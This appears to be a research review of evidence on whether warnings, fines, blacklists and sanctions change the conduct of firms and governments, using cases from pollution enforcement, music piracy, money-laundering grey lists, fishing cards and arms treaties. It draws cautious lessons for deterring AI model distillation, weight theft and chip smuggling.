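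One additional fine reduced violations across the whole state by about two-thirds in the following year. Most of the reduction came from mills that had not been fined. Shimshack and Ward detected no greater improvement at the fined mill than at other mills in the state, which suggests that the fine worked mainly by convincing every mill that the regulator was serious. The reduction shrank to about 27% in the second year. In a cruder comparison, violation rates were 62% lower in years that followed a fine than in other years.

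The intermediate actions (formal orders and notices) had no detectable effect on the mills that received them or on other mills. The estimates are precise enough to rule out an effect on other mills close to that of a fine, but not a modest improvement at the mill that received the order. Inspections, which also cost a mill no money directly, did reduce violations at the inspected mill, though most of the effect had disappeared after a year.

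### Whether the American studies disagree

The status and the press release that changed behaviour in the other two studies both accompanied fines, which may explain why those studies appear to contradict the paper mill result. High-priority plants faced higher fines than other violators, and employers on both sides of OSHA's cut-off had just received penalties of about $40,000. Johnson therefore measured the effect of adding publicity to a substantial penalty.

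Many orders to paper mills had no such penalty behind them. Eighteen jurisdictions issued intermediate actions, but only eight fined anyone for these pollutants during the nine years, so at least ten never followed an order with a fine. A mill manager in one of those states had little reason to expect an order to lead to something worse. An order could also go unnoticed outside the mill, whereas OSHA sent its releases to local newspapers.

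This would reconcile the three studies, and it fits the theory that a credible harsh measure makes the mild ones work, but it remains a conjecture. Shimshack and Ward did not test whether orders worked better in the states that also imposed fines, and neither of the other studies varied the penalty behind the mild measure. Johnson's result also suggests that the regulator need not impose the consequences that make a mild measure work, because a union or an important customer can.

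If the conjecture is right, a regulator that can fine AI developers would gain more from its corrective orders after it had fined one of them. The fine may have less effect on firms elsewhere. Shimshack and Ward assumed that mills respond only to enforcement in their own jurisdiction, so their study did not test whether a fine in one state deterred mills in another. None of the American studies tested a regulator's influence on a foreign firm.

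### Size, visibility and past record

In *When and Why Do Plants Comply*, Gray and Shadbegian (2005) studied air pollution at 116 American pulp and paper mills from 1979 to 1990. Mills owned by larger companies responded less to inspections but more to other enforcement actions. Routine audits might likewise influence small AI developers more than large ones, although decades-old data on paper mills are weak evidence for that.

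Size is also a poor guide to who breaks the rules. Larger mills complied less often with the air rules that Gray and Shadbegian studied, but smaller mills were more likely to break the water rules in Shimshack and Ward's data. A firm's record under other laws is more informative. Gray and Shadbegian found that mills with water pollution or workplace safety violations also complied less with air rules. A regulator choosing which AI firms to watch could therefore learn something from their conduct under privacy or consumer law.

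A bad record does not necessarily make a firm respond more to enforcement. Paper mills that were fined improved hardly more than mills that had only seen a neighbour fined. The high-priority system did make a firm's record an incentive to comply, but it did so by making each further violation more expensive.

Visibility helps when someone nearby pays attention and can act. OSHA's results depended on local newspapers and unions, and a famous company may not face either. No study compared well-known and obscure firms under otherwise equal conditions, so it is unclear whether a leading AI developer would respond more to publicity than a little-known one.

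### French warnings about music piracy

The closest civilian precedent for responding to repeated unauthorised copying comes from music and film. France's HADOPI law of 2009, named after the agency that enforced it, set out a sequence of warnings for illegal file sharing. Copyright owners recorded the internet addresses of file sharers, and internet providers identified the subscribers. A subscriber first received an email, then a second email and a registered letter if the agency detected file sharing on the same connection again within six months. After a third detection, the agency could refer the case for prosecution. A court could impose a fine of up to €1,500 and suspend the subscriber's internet access for up to a month.

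The offence was failing to secure one's connection, so the authorities did not have to prove which member of a household had copied the song.

The main evidence that the law worked comes from music sales. *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales* (Danaher, Smith and colleagues, 2014) compared iTunes sales in France with those in other European countries. Assuming French sales would otherwise have followed the same path as the others, it estimated that the law raised them by 22% to 25%. The rise was larger in genres with more piracy, as one would expect if some pirates had started to buy.

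Critics pointed to another possible cause, the spread of Apple's iPhone, whose owners naturally bought music through iTunes (Techdirt, *iPhone Data Debunks Recording Industry's Report On How French Three Strikes Law*, 2012). If iPhones became popular faster in France than in the comparison countries, sales would have risen without the law. The difference between genres counts against this, unless new iPhone owners happened to prefer the heavily pirated kinds of music. The study also had links to the music industry. Four major record labels supplied the data. Danaher and colleagues disclosed in a 2012 draft that the industry body IFPI had paid Danaher to present the results and write a non-technical version. They said they had carried out the research independently.

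Danaher and colleagues attribute the rise to public awareness of HADOPI, which began growing during the 2009 debate over the bill, but the agency did not send its first warnings until October 2010. If the estimate is right, it mostly shows how a widely discussed threat affected people who had not yet received a warning.

*Graduated Response Policy and the Behavior of Digital Pirates* (Arnold et al., 2014) surveyed French internet users and found no substantial deterrent effect. People who thought detection more likely were no less likely to pirate. Those who knew more about the law and the alternatives tended to move from the file-sharing networks the agency monitored to channels it did not. The answers may be inaccurate because respondents were reporting their own illegal conduct.

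Both findings can be true because they measure different things. Someone who bought a few more songs on iTunes could have kept pirating films. The extra sales might satisfy a copyright owner, but a distiller buying more subscriptions would not satisfy a developer that wants distillation to stop.

Giblin (2014), in *Evaluating Graduated Response*, reviewed the evidence from seven jurisdictions with similar schemes and found little or no sign that they reduced infringement or increased lawful purchases. The evidence included HADOPI's figures, which showed nearly two million first warnings by mid-2013 but fewer than 200,000 second ones. A low detection rate could explain this drop, which supporters took as proof that people stopped. If the agency had a one-in-ten chance of detecting any given file sharer within six months, only a tenth of those with a first warning would receive a second, even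 if nobody had changed their behaviour.

Few people had reason to fear the last step. In June 2013 a French court ordered a 15-day disconnection, which apparently never took place, and the government abolished that penalty for the offence the following month. Sweden's experience also suggests that the prospect of punishment matters more than the number of steps before it. A law of April 2009 let copyright owners obtain file sharers' identities and sue them. *Piracy and Music Sales* (Adermon and Liang, 2014) compared Sweden with Norway and Finland and found that internet traffic fell by 16% and music sales rose by 36% in the first six months. Both effects then almost disappeared, probably because enforcement was weak.

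More recent research suggests that a threatening message can backfire. *Psychological Reactance to Anti-Piracy Messages Explained by Gender and Attitudes* (Whitman, Murad and Cox, 2024) reports an experiment with 962 people who had pirated films or television, some of whom saw anti-piracy messages. One threatening message reduced women's intended piracy by more than half but increased men's by 18%. The experiment measured intentions after a single message, so it does not show what people would do after a series of personal warnings.

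### Where the comparison with AI fails

Unauthorised distillation and file sharing both consist of many small acts that are easy to repeat. In both cases, the responder sees an account or an internet address, has to work out who is behind it, and often depends on an intermediary to act. Copiers can also move to channels that nobody monitors, as the better-informed French pirates did, and a distiller who switches to a new reseller after a warning is doing much the same.

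The differences mostly make distillation harder to stop with warnings. A French household usually had one internet connection and would have felt its loss, while a distiller can treat losing a few hundred accounts as a business expense. The French authorities could also reach almost every subscriber through domestic providers and courts, which is seldom possible with a foreign developer.

People who stopped pirating music could also buy the same song legally for about a euro. Developers' terms of service often leave distillers no lawful equivalent. A warned distiller would have to give up the training data or build it by other means, at much greater expense. Some might accept a licence for limited distillation instead, but developers have reason not to equip their rivals by selling one.

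The comparison with illegal music downloads is weakest for stolen weights. A record label could tolerate two detected offences before the penalty because no single download did it much harm, but a single theft of model weights does the developer serious harm.

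## Statistical studies of states

No regulator oversees a government that shelters a company with a stolen model or lets restricted chips pass through its ports, but other governments can list it, grade it or threaten it. Governments have done this often enough in other fields, especially money laundering, human trafficking and illegal fishing, for researchers to compare countries. As with firms, the comparison is difficult because the listed countries had weaker laws or enforcement before they were listed.

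### How a country gets on and off the grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries and the European Commission created, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It cannot fine a country or restrict its trade. Its main tool is a pair of public lists, which it updates every February, June and October.

The process begins with an evaluation, in which a team of about five experts studies a country's laws, visits for about ten working days and drafts a report (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*). FATF's members discuss the report at least 27 weeks after the visit. In the round of evaluations that began in 2013, a country came under review for listing if, for example, it received one of the two lowest ratings on at least 20 of FATF's 40 recommendations. It then usually had a year to fix the worst problems.

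If a country does too little in that time, it agrees to an action plan with deadlines for resolving its weaknesses, and FATF publishes the country's name on its *grey list* (2026) of countries under increased monitoring. Listed countries report their progress regularly. Once FATF considers a country's plan complete, it sends a team to confirm this and then removes the country from the list. In June 2026, FATF removed Algeria and Namibia and added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina, according to the New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs' *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2026).

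A country that makes too little progress can move to the black list, as Myanmar did in October 2022. FATF then asks governments to make their banks check business with that country more strictly. For Iran and North Korea, it also calls for financial restrictions, which amount to sanctions. Grey listing is milder and combines public naming with closer supervision.

Countries on the grey list have already promised to cooperate, so their record of completing action plans is poor evidence of how a defiant government would respond.

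### Whether banks enforce the list

Transactions with countries on FATF's grey list remain legal, but a listing may still cost a country money. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) argues that enforcement comes from banks and investors, who treat a listing as credible information about risk and may lend or invest less. This gives the government a reason to reform. The pressure depends on the country competing for foreign money.

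Lagarda and Verastegui add that many banks have automated systems that change a country's risk level only when FATF publishes its list. Publication can therefore set off stricter checks even if everyone expected the listing.

Some early studies found that a listing cost a country little or nothing, but Morse found a large fall in bank lending. Kida and Paetzold (2021), two researchers at the International Monetary Fund, later studied all kinds of capital in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*. They compared inflows to emerging and developing countries around the time of a listing with what other conditions would predict. They started with 2,842 possible control variables, including interest rates and credit ratings, and used a statistical method to select those that mattered. The table compares their result with an earlier and a later one.

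| Study | Listed countries in the sample | What fell | Estimated fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morse | 10 | Cross-border bank lending to the country | 15–16% |
| Kida and Paetzold | 28 | All capital inflows | 7.6% of quarterly GDP |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | 45 | Bank and capital inflows, measured separately | 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |

For a country that produces $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, Kida and Paetzold's estimate means that $1.9 billion less capital comes in each quarter around the listing. Lagarda and Verastegui's main estimate for capital inflows, a fall of 2.3%, would be about $575 million. Part of the gap comes from the choice of period. Kida and Paetzold counted three quarters on either side of the listing, and their estimate drops to 4.8% when they count only one. Lagarda and Verastegui also included richer countries, but that explains little of the gap, because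 their estimate for emerging and developing countries alone is about 2.5%.

Morse's estimate is the least reliable. Her analysis left out most of the 47 countries listed during the period she studied because data were missing. With all 47 included, the estimated fall in bank lending is about 2% and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although this estimate omits her controls for economic conditions. Filling in the missing data statistically does not restore the effect either. This may be because banks consult dozens of competing lists and buy risk profiles of individual clients, which are more informative than a country's place on FATF's list.

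A listing probably costs many countries some foreign money, but the amount is very uncertain. Fear of a loss can also persuade a government to reform, whether or not the loss would occur. Business groups and officials in Thailand and the Philippines pushed for reform because they feared being listed. Reform does not fully undo the loss. Lagarda and Verastegui found that inflows recovered by only 40% to 70% after countries were removed from the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

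None of these estimates shows that a listing reduces money laundering. Some of the missing money may have moved to channels that banks do not record, though Kida and Paetzold found only slight evidence of this. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) cite estimates that authorities intercept, seize or confiscate between 0.1% and 1.1% of illicit funds, and note that there is no good evidence of how much the rules deter the rest. A country can therefore complete its plan and leave the list without anyone knowing whether criminals there launder less.

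### Trafficking grades and new criminal laws

The US State Department has graded other governments' efforts against human trafficking every year since 2001. A country with the lowest grade, Tier 3, can lose some American aid. The next grade up is a watch list for governments close to Tier 3. Since 2008, US law has generally limited a country to two years in a row on the watch list. After that, the department must move the country down to Tier 3 unless it has earned a better grade or the US government grants a waiver.

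*Politics by number* (Kelley and Simmons, 2015) found that countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime when the report covered them, and also when they were on the watch list. In a 2014 lecture, Simmons said that being on the watch list made a country 4.5 times more likely to do so (*Simmons gives lecture on human trafficking*, The Daily Princetonian, 2014). The size of the effect depends on how many countries would have passed such a law anyway. If 4% of comparable countries would otherwise do so in a given year, the watch list would raise the share to about 18%, and most countries on it would still not have acted by the end of the year.

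Kelley and Simmons attribute the effect to social pressure. The possible loss of aid may also have contributed, because being on the watch list shows a government how close it is to a penalty. A United Nations protocol adopted in 2000 added further pressure by requiring its parties to pass trafficking laws. Brookings' *Scorecard diplomacy* maps the spread of these laws between 2001 and 2014, but the maps alone cannot show how much of the spread was due to the grades and how much to the protocol.

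A new law is weaker evidence of success than a change in conduct. A parliament can pass a law in a single session, but enforcing it takes trained police, willing prosecutors and money every year. A government that wants a better grade has a reason to pass laws, because foreign officials can verify them most easily. Researchers have a similar reason to count laws, since trafficking is hidden and the number of known cases may rise when police get better at finding them.

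The same could happen with AI. A government accused of tolerating chip smuggling could pass a strict licensing law and never inspect a data centre. A better test would be whether inspectors can find the chips that importers have declared.

### Yellow and red cards for fishing

The European Union responds to illegal fishing in a clearer sequence. If a country fails to control its fleet or the fish it exports, the European Commission opens a dialogue with its government and can give it a yellow card. A country that does not reform enough can receive a red card, which bans it from selling seafood to the EU (Pew Charitable Trusts' *New Analysis Highlights Common Failures in Fight Against Illegal Fishing* (2016)).

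A yellow card does not restrict trade. EUbusiness reported that Ecuador's card was a warning that gave the country a reasonable time to correct the situation. But the Commission announces yellow cards publicly, and the announcement can damage the reputation of a country's seafood before any ban.

The EU lifted South Korea's yellow card in April 2015 after the country tightened the law on its long-distance fleet. For Belize, a yellow card in 2012 was not enough, and the EU imposed a ban in early 2014. Belize had handed its ship registry to a private company, and the EU suspected that dishonest operators were registering there to avoid controls. After the ban, Belize took the registry back and struck off ships with a record of illegal fishing, and the EU lifted the ban before the end of the year, according to IUU Watch's *Third country carding* (2016).

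Belize's case seems to show that a ban can succeed where a formal notice has failed. However, the owner of a ship that loses one country's flag can look for another. The reform cleaned up Belize's registry, but it may have moved some of the illegal fishing elsewhere.

By January 2018 the Commission had given yellow cards to 25 countries, and three of them were still under a ban (Oceana, *The impact of the IUU Regulation*, 2018). Some of the other 22 had not yet satisfied the Commission. *Effects of the EU's carding system for IUU fishing on its trading* used trade data from 2004 to 2020 for 26 countries and found that cards reduced their fish trade, and that red cards reduced it most. Countries with more corruption or a growing wild catch were less likely to have their card removed.

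These results concern trade and the Commission's decisions, not the number of illegal catches. Because a country can sell the same fish outside Europe, the threat of a ban is strongest against exporters that would struggle to replace European buyers, just as a chip restriction is strongest against a developer with no other supplier.

### Why threats appear to work better than sanctions

The yellow card is an implicit threat, and research on economic sanctions suggests that threats succeed more often than the sanctions that follow them. *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner 2003) argues that a government that expects a sanction to harm it more than giving way would does better to give way before the sanction begins. Most successes should therefore come from threats that are never carried out. Drezner found support for this in data on sanctions with economic or regulatory aims.

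Researchers later built a larger dataset, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES), which covers 1945 to 2005 and includes threats that never led to a sanction. *Using the Carrot as the Stick* summarises research that used TIES and found that threats were far more effective when the threatened sanctions would impose severe costs.

The comparison between threats and sanctions has a selection problem. Suppose a government threatens 100 states and 40 give way. It then imposes sanctions on the other 60, and six of those give way. Threats have a success rate of 40% and sanctions a rate of 10%, but the government sanctioned only states that had already resisted its threats. Sanctions might have had a higher success rate against the first 40.

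The government still has to carry out its threats, since the 40 states gave in only because they believed sanctions would follow. The 40% figure would also not be a good forecast for a new threat, because governments choose whom to threaten and may avoid disputes they expect to lose.

Some restrictions fall outside the comparison because they come with no clear demand. In EconoFact's *Economic Sanctions as a Foreign Policy Tool* (2024), Drezner puts the American chip controls on China in this group, along with the Western technology embargo on the Soviet Union. Such controls may slow a rival, but the rival cannot end them by complying. A government that wants to stop a particular distillation campaign would have to say what the other side must do and what it would get in return.

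### Criticism from allies and from rivals

The effect of public criticism also depends on who makes it. Under the United Nations' Universal Periodic Review, governments examine one another's human rights records and make recommendations. In *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime*, Terman and Byun (2021) found that rivals were more likely to raise sensitive issues that threatened the legitimacy of the government under review, while friendly states were more inclined to avoid them.

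In *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, Terman uses data from many countries, survey experiments and case studies to examine the effects of shaming states. She concludes that allies are the most effective critics but often hesitate to impose meaningful penalties, while rivals condemn readily but often provoke a counterproductive response. A leader can present a rival's criticism as an attack on the nation, which makes compliance look like surrender. Shaming has sometimes led governments to treat people worse.

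Part of the difference may come from what each side asks for. If friends mostly raise easier issues, governments will accept more of their recommendations even if friendship has no influence. Survey experiments help because the researcher can keep the criticism the same and change only the country that makes it. But they measure public opinion, which a government may not follow.

If Terman is right, American accusations that Chinese developers steal models could give Beijing more reason to defend those developers, especially if it regards AI as a matter of national strength. A complaint from a state on good terms with China might be more persuasive, but such a state also has more to lose by complaining. It is uncertain whether findings about human rights apply to distillation, because a government can usually let a company settle a commercial complaint without risking its own hold on power.

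### Dependence, capacity and alliances

States differ most clearly in how much they need outside money. Lagarda and Verastegui found that a grey listing reduced bank inflows by 2.1% of quarterly GDP in emerging and developing countries and by 0.9% in advanced economies. The fall was also larger in countries more open to trade and foreign capital. *Using the Carrot as the Stick* argues that aid gives the United States similar leverage, since a government that receives it has something to lose as soon as it is threatened.

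Pressure on a dependent state can also hurt people who had no part in the violation. Just Security reports that grey listing often leads the World Bank and commercial lenders to treat a whole country as high-risk and slow or stop payments. The government may then have less money for the inspectors and prosecutors that its action plan requires.

Administrative capacity therefore limits what any listing can achieve. The fishing data fit this, since corrupt governments found it harder to get a card removed. But corruption may reflect a lack of will as much as a lack of means. FATF partly acknowledged the problem in October 2024, when it changed its criteria to prioritize richer countries and those with larger financial sectors.

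An alliance can make a state more responsive to pressure, particularly if the state also depends on its ally. Drezner cites Israel, whose government gave way to American economic pressure and attended the Madrid peace conference in 1991. But allies may also expect leniency. The evidence on shaming suggests that the governments with the most influence over a state are often the least willing to use that influence.

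### Almost no major powers

Very few of the states in these studies are major powers. FATF has never grey-listed the United States or China. It had Russia on an earlier list of uncooperative countries from 2000 to 2002, and it suspended Russia's membership in 2023 without adding it to the grey list. Larger economies such as Turkey and South Africa have been grey-listed, but neither can retaliate nearly as strongly as China. Kida and Paetzold excluded China from their sample because of its size and other unusual features. The EU had not given China a fishing card by the end of 2025, although China has the world's largest long-distance fleet.

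Good compliance cannot fully explain these absences. FATF's members decide by consensus, and most major powers are members. Afronomicslaw's *Grey-Listing, Global Anti-Money Laundering Regulation and the Classic Divide* points out that FATF has not listed leading centres of financial secrecy such as Singapore, Luxembourg and Japan, and argues that FATF had a credible case against Canada. If powerful states can keep themselves off a list, researchers cannot observe how those states would react to being listed.

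The trafficking report is an exception because the State Department can grade China and Russia without their consent. It lowered both to Tier 3, the lowest grade, in 2013. China moved up to the watch list in 2014 and returned to Tier 3 in 2017, while Russia remained in Tier 3. Two countries are too few for a statistical estimate, and neither depends on the American aid that a low grade puts at risk.

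These data therefore do not show whether listing a major power would change its conduct. The estimates for smaller countries do not show this either, because those states needed foreign lenders, buyers or donors and had little means of retaliating. For major powers, the evidence has to come from individual disputes, such as the American threat of sanctions over Chinese cyber theft in 2015.

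## Histories of treaties, export controls and cyber theft

The history of a single dispute can show details that are lost in averages over many countries, such as what the responder asked for, when the target gave way and what else changed that month. Such histories are most useful for studying powerful or well-protected states, which rarely appear in the statistics. None of the five histories below involves AI, but the drafters of proposed AI treaties have copied some of the treaty clauses discussed.

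Three of the histories concern treaties with their own procedures for responding to a breach. Dunworth (2019), in *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties*, places such responses on a continuum from technical help, through public shaming and suspended privileges, to sanctions. She notes that governments have seldom taken disputes about weapons of mass destruction to the International Court of Justice, so enforcement has relied mostly on the treaties' own procedures.

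### Nuclear inspections in North Korea and Iran

States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check the declaration. If the agency suspects that a declaration is incomplete, it can request a special inspection, including at sites the state never declared. If the state refuses, the agency's 35-member Board of Governors can call the inspection urgent and demand it without delay. After that, the board can report the state to the UN Security Council. It can also withdraw technical aid and recommend that the agency's General Conference, in which all members vote, suspend the state's rights as a member. Only the Security Council can impose economic sanctions that bind other countries, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

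In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation. Chemical analysis by the International Atomic Energy Agency indicated that it had done so several times and probably had more plutonium than it admitted. In February 1993 the agency requested a special inspection of two sites that it suspected of holding waste from this work, and its board gave North Korea a month to agree. North Korea instead announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and on 1 April the board reported it to the UN Security Council. The Council asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. That June, after talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect.

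The International Atomic Energy Agency took its case against North Korea to the Security Council less than two months after requesting a special inspection. North Korea changed its conduct only 20 months after the request, in October 1994, when it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The freeze lasted about eight years, and the special inspection never took place. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

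Either the American offer or fear of war could explain the freeze without the agency's procedure. In June 1994 the United States was seeking sanctions and considering an attack on the reactor site when former President Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang to negotiate. The procedure did give the United States an independent finding to cite. But one of its intermediate steps clearly failed. When the board withdrew technical aid that June, North Korea responded by leaving the agency, so the board lost what influence it had over North Korea as a member.

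The board moved much more slowly against Iran. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed a secret uranium enrichment plant, and in November 2003 the agency reported that Iran had concealed nuclear work for 18 years. By then Iran had promised Britain, France and Germany that it would suspend enrichment, so the board did not report Iran to the Security Council. The suspension lasted, with interruptions, until early 2006. The board reported Iran that February, and Iran responded by ending the extra inspections it had voluntarily accepted. The Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006, three years after the agency's report.

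Iran therefore gave up more while the board was only threatening to report it to the Security Council than after the board did so. This fits the research on sanction threats, but Iran may also have suspended enrichment because the United States had just invaded neighbouring Iraq.

In 2015 Iran agreed to hold no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and to allow much closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. The International Atomic Energy Agency's compliance procedure had begun twelve years earlier, but other causes of the deal seem more important. American and European sanctions had cut Iran's oil exports by about half starting in 2012, Iranians had elected a president who promised to end the sanctions, and the United States had accepted that Iran would keep some enrichment. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019, a year after the United States withdrew.

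On 12 June 2025 the board again found Iran in non-compliance. Israel attacked Iran the next day, the United States joined in, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. UN sanctions returned in September. By November inspectors had gone five months without being able to verify some 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Since the attacks, military force has shaped the dispute more than the agency's procedure has, so Iran's conduct is weak evidence of what the board's finding would have achieved alone.

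### Syria's suspended vote

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after an attack near Damascus that killed more than 1,400 civilians. It declared only part of its stockpile, as Yeni Şafak (2025) recounts, and attacks with chlorine and the nerve agent sarin continued. In 2020 investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the convention, found that the Syrian air force had carried out three such attacks on the village of Latamenah in 2017.

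In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities behind the attacks, and to explain the gaps in its original declaration. By October Syria had made no progress on any of these, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*. Article XII of the convention allows the conference of all members to restrict or suspend a state's rights until it complies. The conference did so in April 2021 by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. Asharq Al-Awsat reported that Syria, Russia, China and Iran voted against it.

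Syria lost the right to vote in the conference and the Executive Council, to stand for election to the council and to hold office in either body. It remained a member, as the Syrian Network for Human Rights points out, so it still had to declare its weapons and admit inspectors. Expulsion would have released it from those duties. The suspension falls between a warning and a sanction, although the press called it a punishment, because it affected only Syria's standing in the organisation and was due to end when Syria complied.

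The suspension came four years after the attacks and nine months after the council's demand. Bashar al-Assad's government still had not complied when rebels overthrew it in December 2024. The new government cooperated with inspectors and agreed to destroy weapons that Assad had hidden. On 9 July 2026 the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, citing a "significant change in circumstances", according to DW. In *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026), Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs credits months of Qatari diplomacy for the consensus.

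The change of government explains Syria's cooperation far better than the loss of its vote does. L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) describes the suspension as largely symbolic. Assad depended on Russian and Iranian support in a civil war and was already under heavy Western sanctions, so a vote in The Hague can't have mattered much to him. A pause in chemical attacks after 2021 would not be good evidence that the suspension worked either, because the attacks that international investigators had attributed to his forces by then all dated from 2018 or earlier.

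The suspension may have been more useful after Assad fell, because the OPCW could offer to lift it for a new government that wanted international recognition. But that government would probably have cooperated anyway, because it had no reason to defend its enemy's weapons and also wanted relief from economic sanctions.

The way Syria's suspension ended could matter for other agreements. In 2021 the conference required Syria to complete every measure before it could regain its rights. OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) instead let the Executive Council decide on reinstatement after "taking into account any progress made", and added that this set no precedent. Destroying and verifying old weapons takes years, so the original condition would have penalised the new government for delays it could not avoid. The drawback is that a future violator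 may also expect members to relax their conditions. Newsday (2026) reports that no other member had lost its rights in this way, so there is no other case to compare.

### Russia and the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires countries to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1992 its parties adopted a list of three responses to non-compliance: providing assistance, issuing a caution, and suspending rights and privileges, such as trade in the controlled chemicals or access to funding. A country may report itself, and a committee of ten parties examines each case and makes recommendations.

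Industrialised countries had to stop producing and consuming CFCs, with small exceptions, by 1 January 1996. In May 1995 Russia and several other countries in the region announced that they would miss the deadline and asked for more time. The committee treated this as an admission of future non-compliance, which allowed it to act before the breach.

In December 1995 the parties declined to move the deadline. They asked Russia for better data and a detailed plan, supported international funding on condition that Russia worked with the committee, and allowed it to export the chemicals only to a few former Soviet states. The other parties adopted the decision over Russia's objection. Three years later a group of governments pledged $19 million through the World Bank to close Russia's CFC factories. Production ended in December 2000, almost five years after the deadline.

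Money is the obvious alternative explanation for the closures. The factories were old, Russian output had already fallen steeply as the economy collapsed after 1990, and the owners probably preferred the payments to continued production. The export limits may have added little, since smugglers continued to bring Russian CFCs to Western markets. But donors might not have paid for closures without reliable data on what each factory produced, and the committee obtained much of that data by making it a condition of support. The assistance and the pressure were part of one package, so it is not possible to separate their effects in this case.

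Russia's breach fits the view of Chayes and Chayes that states often fail to comply because they lack the means. Dunworth similarly notes that most members of weapons treaties never had the weapons and mainly need help passing laws and training officials. Although Russia had a nuclear arsenal and a Security Council veto, it behaved more like a dependent state in this dispute because it needed foreign money and gained little strategic advantage from making refrigerants. Major-power status is therefore a poor guide to how a government will respond unless the violation concerns something it considers important to its power.

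### American end-use checks in China

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sends officers abroad to visit buyers of American technology. During these visits, called end-use checks, the officers confirm that the buyer is genuine and is using the goods as it said it would. China's Ministry of Commerce controls the schedule of checks in China. A former Commerce Department official said the ministry sometimes gave officers only half a day to complete a check, Export Compliance Daily (2022) reported.

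Axelrod (2023), who led export enforcement at the Commerce Department, told Congress that the Chinese government had allowed no end-use checks for more than two years before October 2022. BIS therefore could not tell whether certain Chinese buyers were diverting goods. The government had obstructed inspections, but no violation by the firms had been proven.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can put a buyer on its Unverified List when it cannot confirm that the buyer is legitimate and reliable. According to the bureau's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022), a listed firm can no longer receive goods under exceptions to the licensing rules, and its suppliers must obtain a signed statement from it before sending goods that need no licence. Listing is inconvenient and makes some suppliers nervous, but it is much milder than being on the Entity List, where BIS often presumes that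 it will refuse a licence.

On 7 October 2022 BIS added 31 Chinese parties to the Unverified List, including the memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory, and announced a policy with two deadlines. If a foreign government has not made a check possible within 60 days of BIS's request, BIS may put the firm on the Unverified List. If another 60 days pass without a successful check, BIS may move the firm to the Entity List. Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* explains that for firms already on the Unverified List, the second period began on the day of the announcement. It therefore ended on 6 December.

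A Chinese firm could not get off the Unverified List by cooperating on its own, because proving that it was a genuine and reliable buyer required, in practice, a visit that it could not arrange without the ministry. The policy therefore burdened firms in order to change their government's conduct. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acknowledged this by rewording its Entity List rules to cover a firm that is a risk only because its government prevents checks. In an Indian case, by contrast, BIS listed a company partly for its own evasive conduct, which the company could have ended (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

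The first results came on 6 December, the day the deadline expired, when BIS's head, Alan Estevez, said the ministry had become more forthcoming. He added that such changes had happened before and might not last (Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022)). Ten days later BIS removed 26 Chinese parties from the Unverified List after verifying them. About ten of these were among the 31 it had added in October.

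On the same day, BIS moved nine Russian firms from the Unverified List to the Entity List. The Federal Register's *Revisions to the Unverified List and the Entity List* (2022) attributes the move to the Russian government's sustained refusal to arrange checks. BIS would now refuse licences to export American goods of any kind to these firms. It later moved every other Russian company on the Unverified List to the Entity List, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024).

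Russia and China faced the same rule, but China had much more to lose. The United States had already imposed strict export controls on Russia in February 2022, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), so Entity listing threatened little remaining trade. The war in Ukraine also gave the Russian government another reason to keep American officials out of its companies. Chinese firms still bought large quantities of American technology, and their government could protect that trade by allowing a visit. The comparison suggests that a threat to restrict access works only while the target still has access. But it is far from a clean test, because the war also affected almost every other part of US-Russian relations.

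Firms could also pass a check and still be restricted. Shanghai Micro Electronics was among the 26 verified parties, but BIS put it on the Entity List the same day. Yangtze Memory also moved from the Unverified List to the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022) gives reasons for both decisions that are unrelated to obstructed checks. Such cases could weaken the policy, since a government has less reason to admit inspectors if it expects the firm to be restricted whatever they find.

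### Whether the deadline opened the doors

By June 2023 BIS had completed more than 90 checks in China in seven months (Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China* (2023)). Axelrod put the first-year total at more than 130 and credited the new policy, which he had introduced himself. An independent audit provides a rough test of his account. It counted planned visits to goods already shipped to China or Hong Kong, grouped by fiscal year, which begins in October.

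| Fiscal year | Planned visits | Share of exports |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 84 | 1 in 18,600 |
| 2021 | 84 | 1 in 24,600 |
| 2022 | 62 | 1 in 32,600 |
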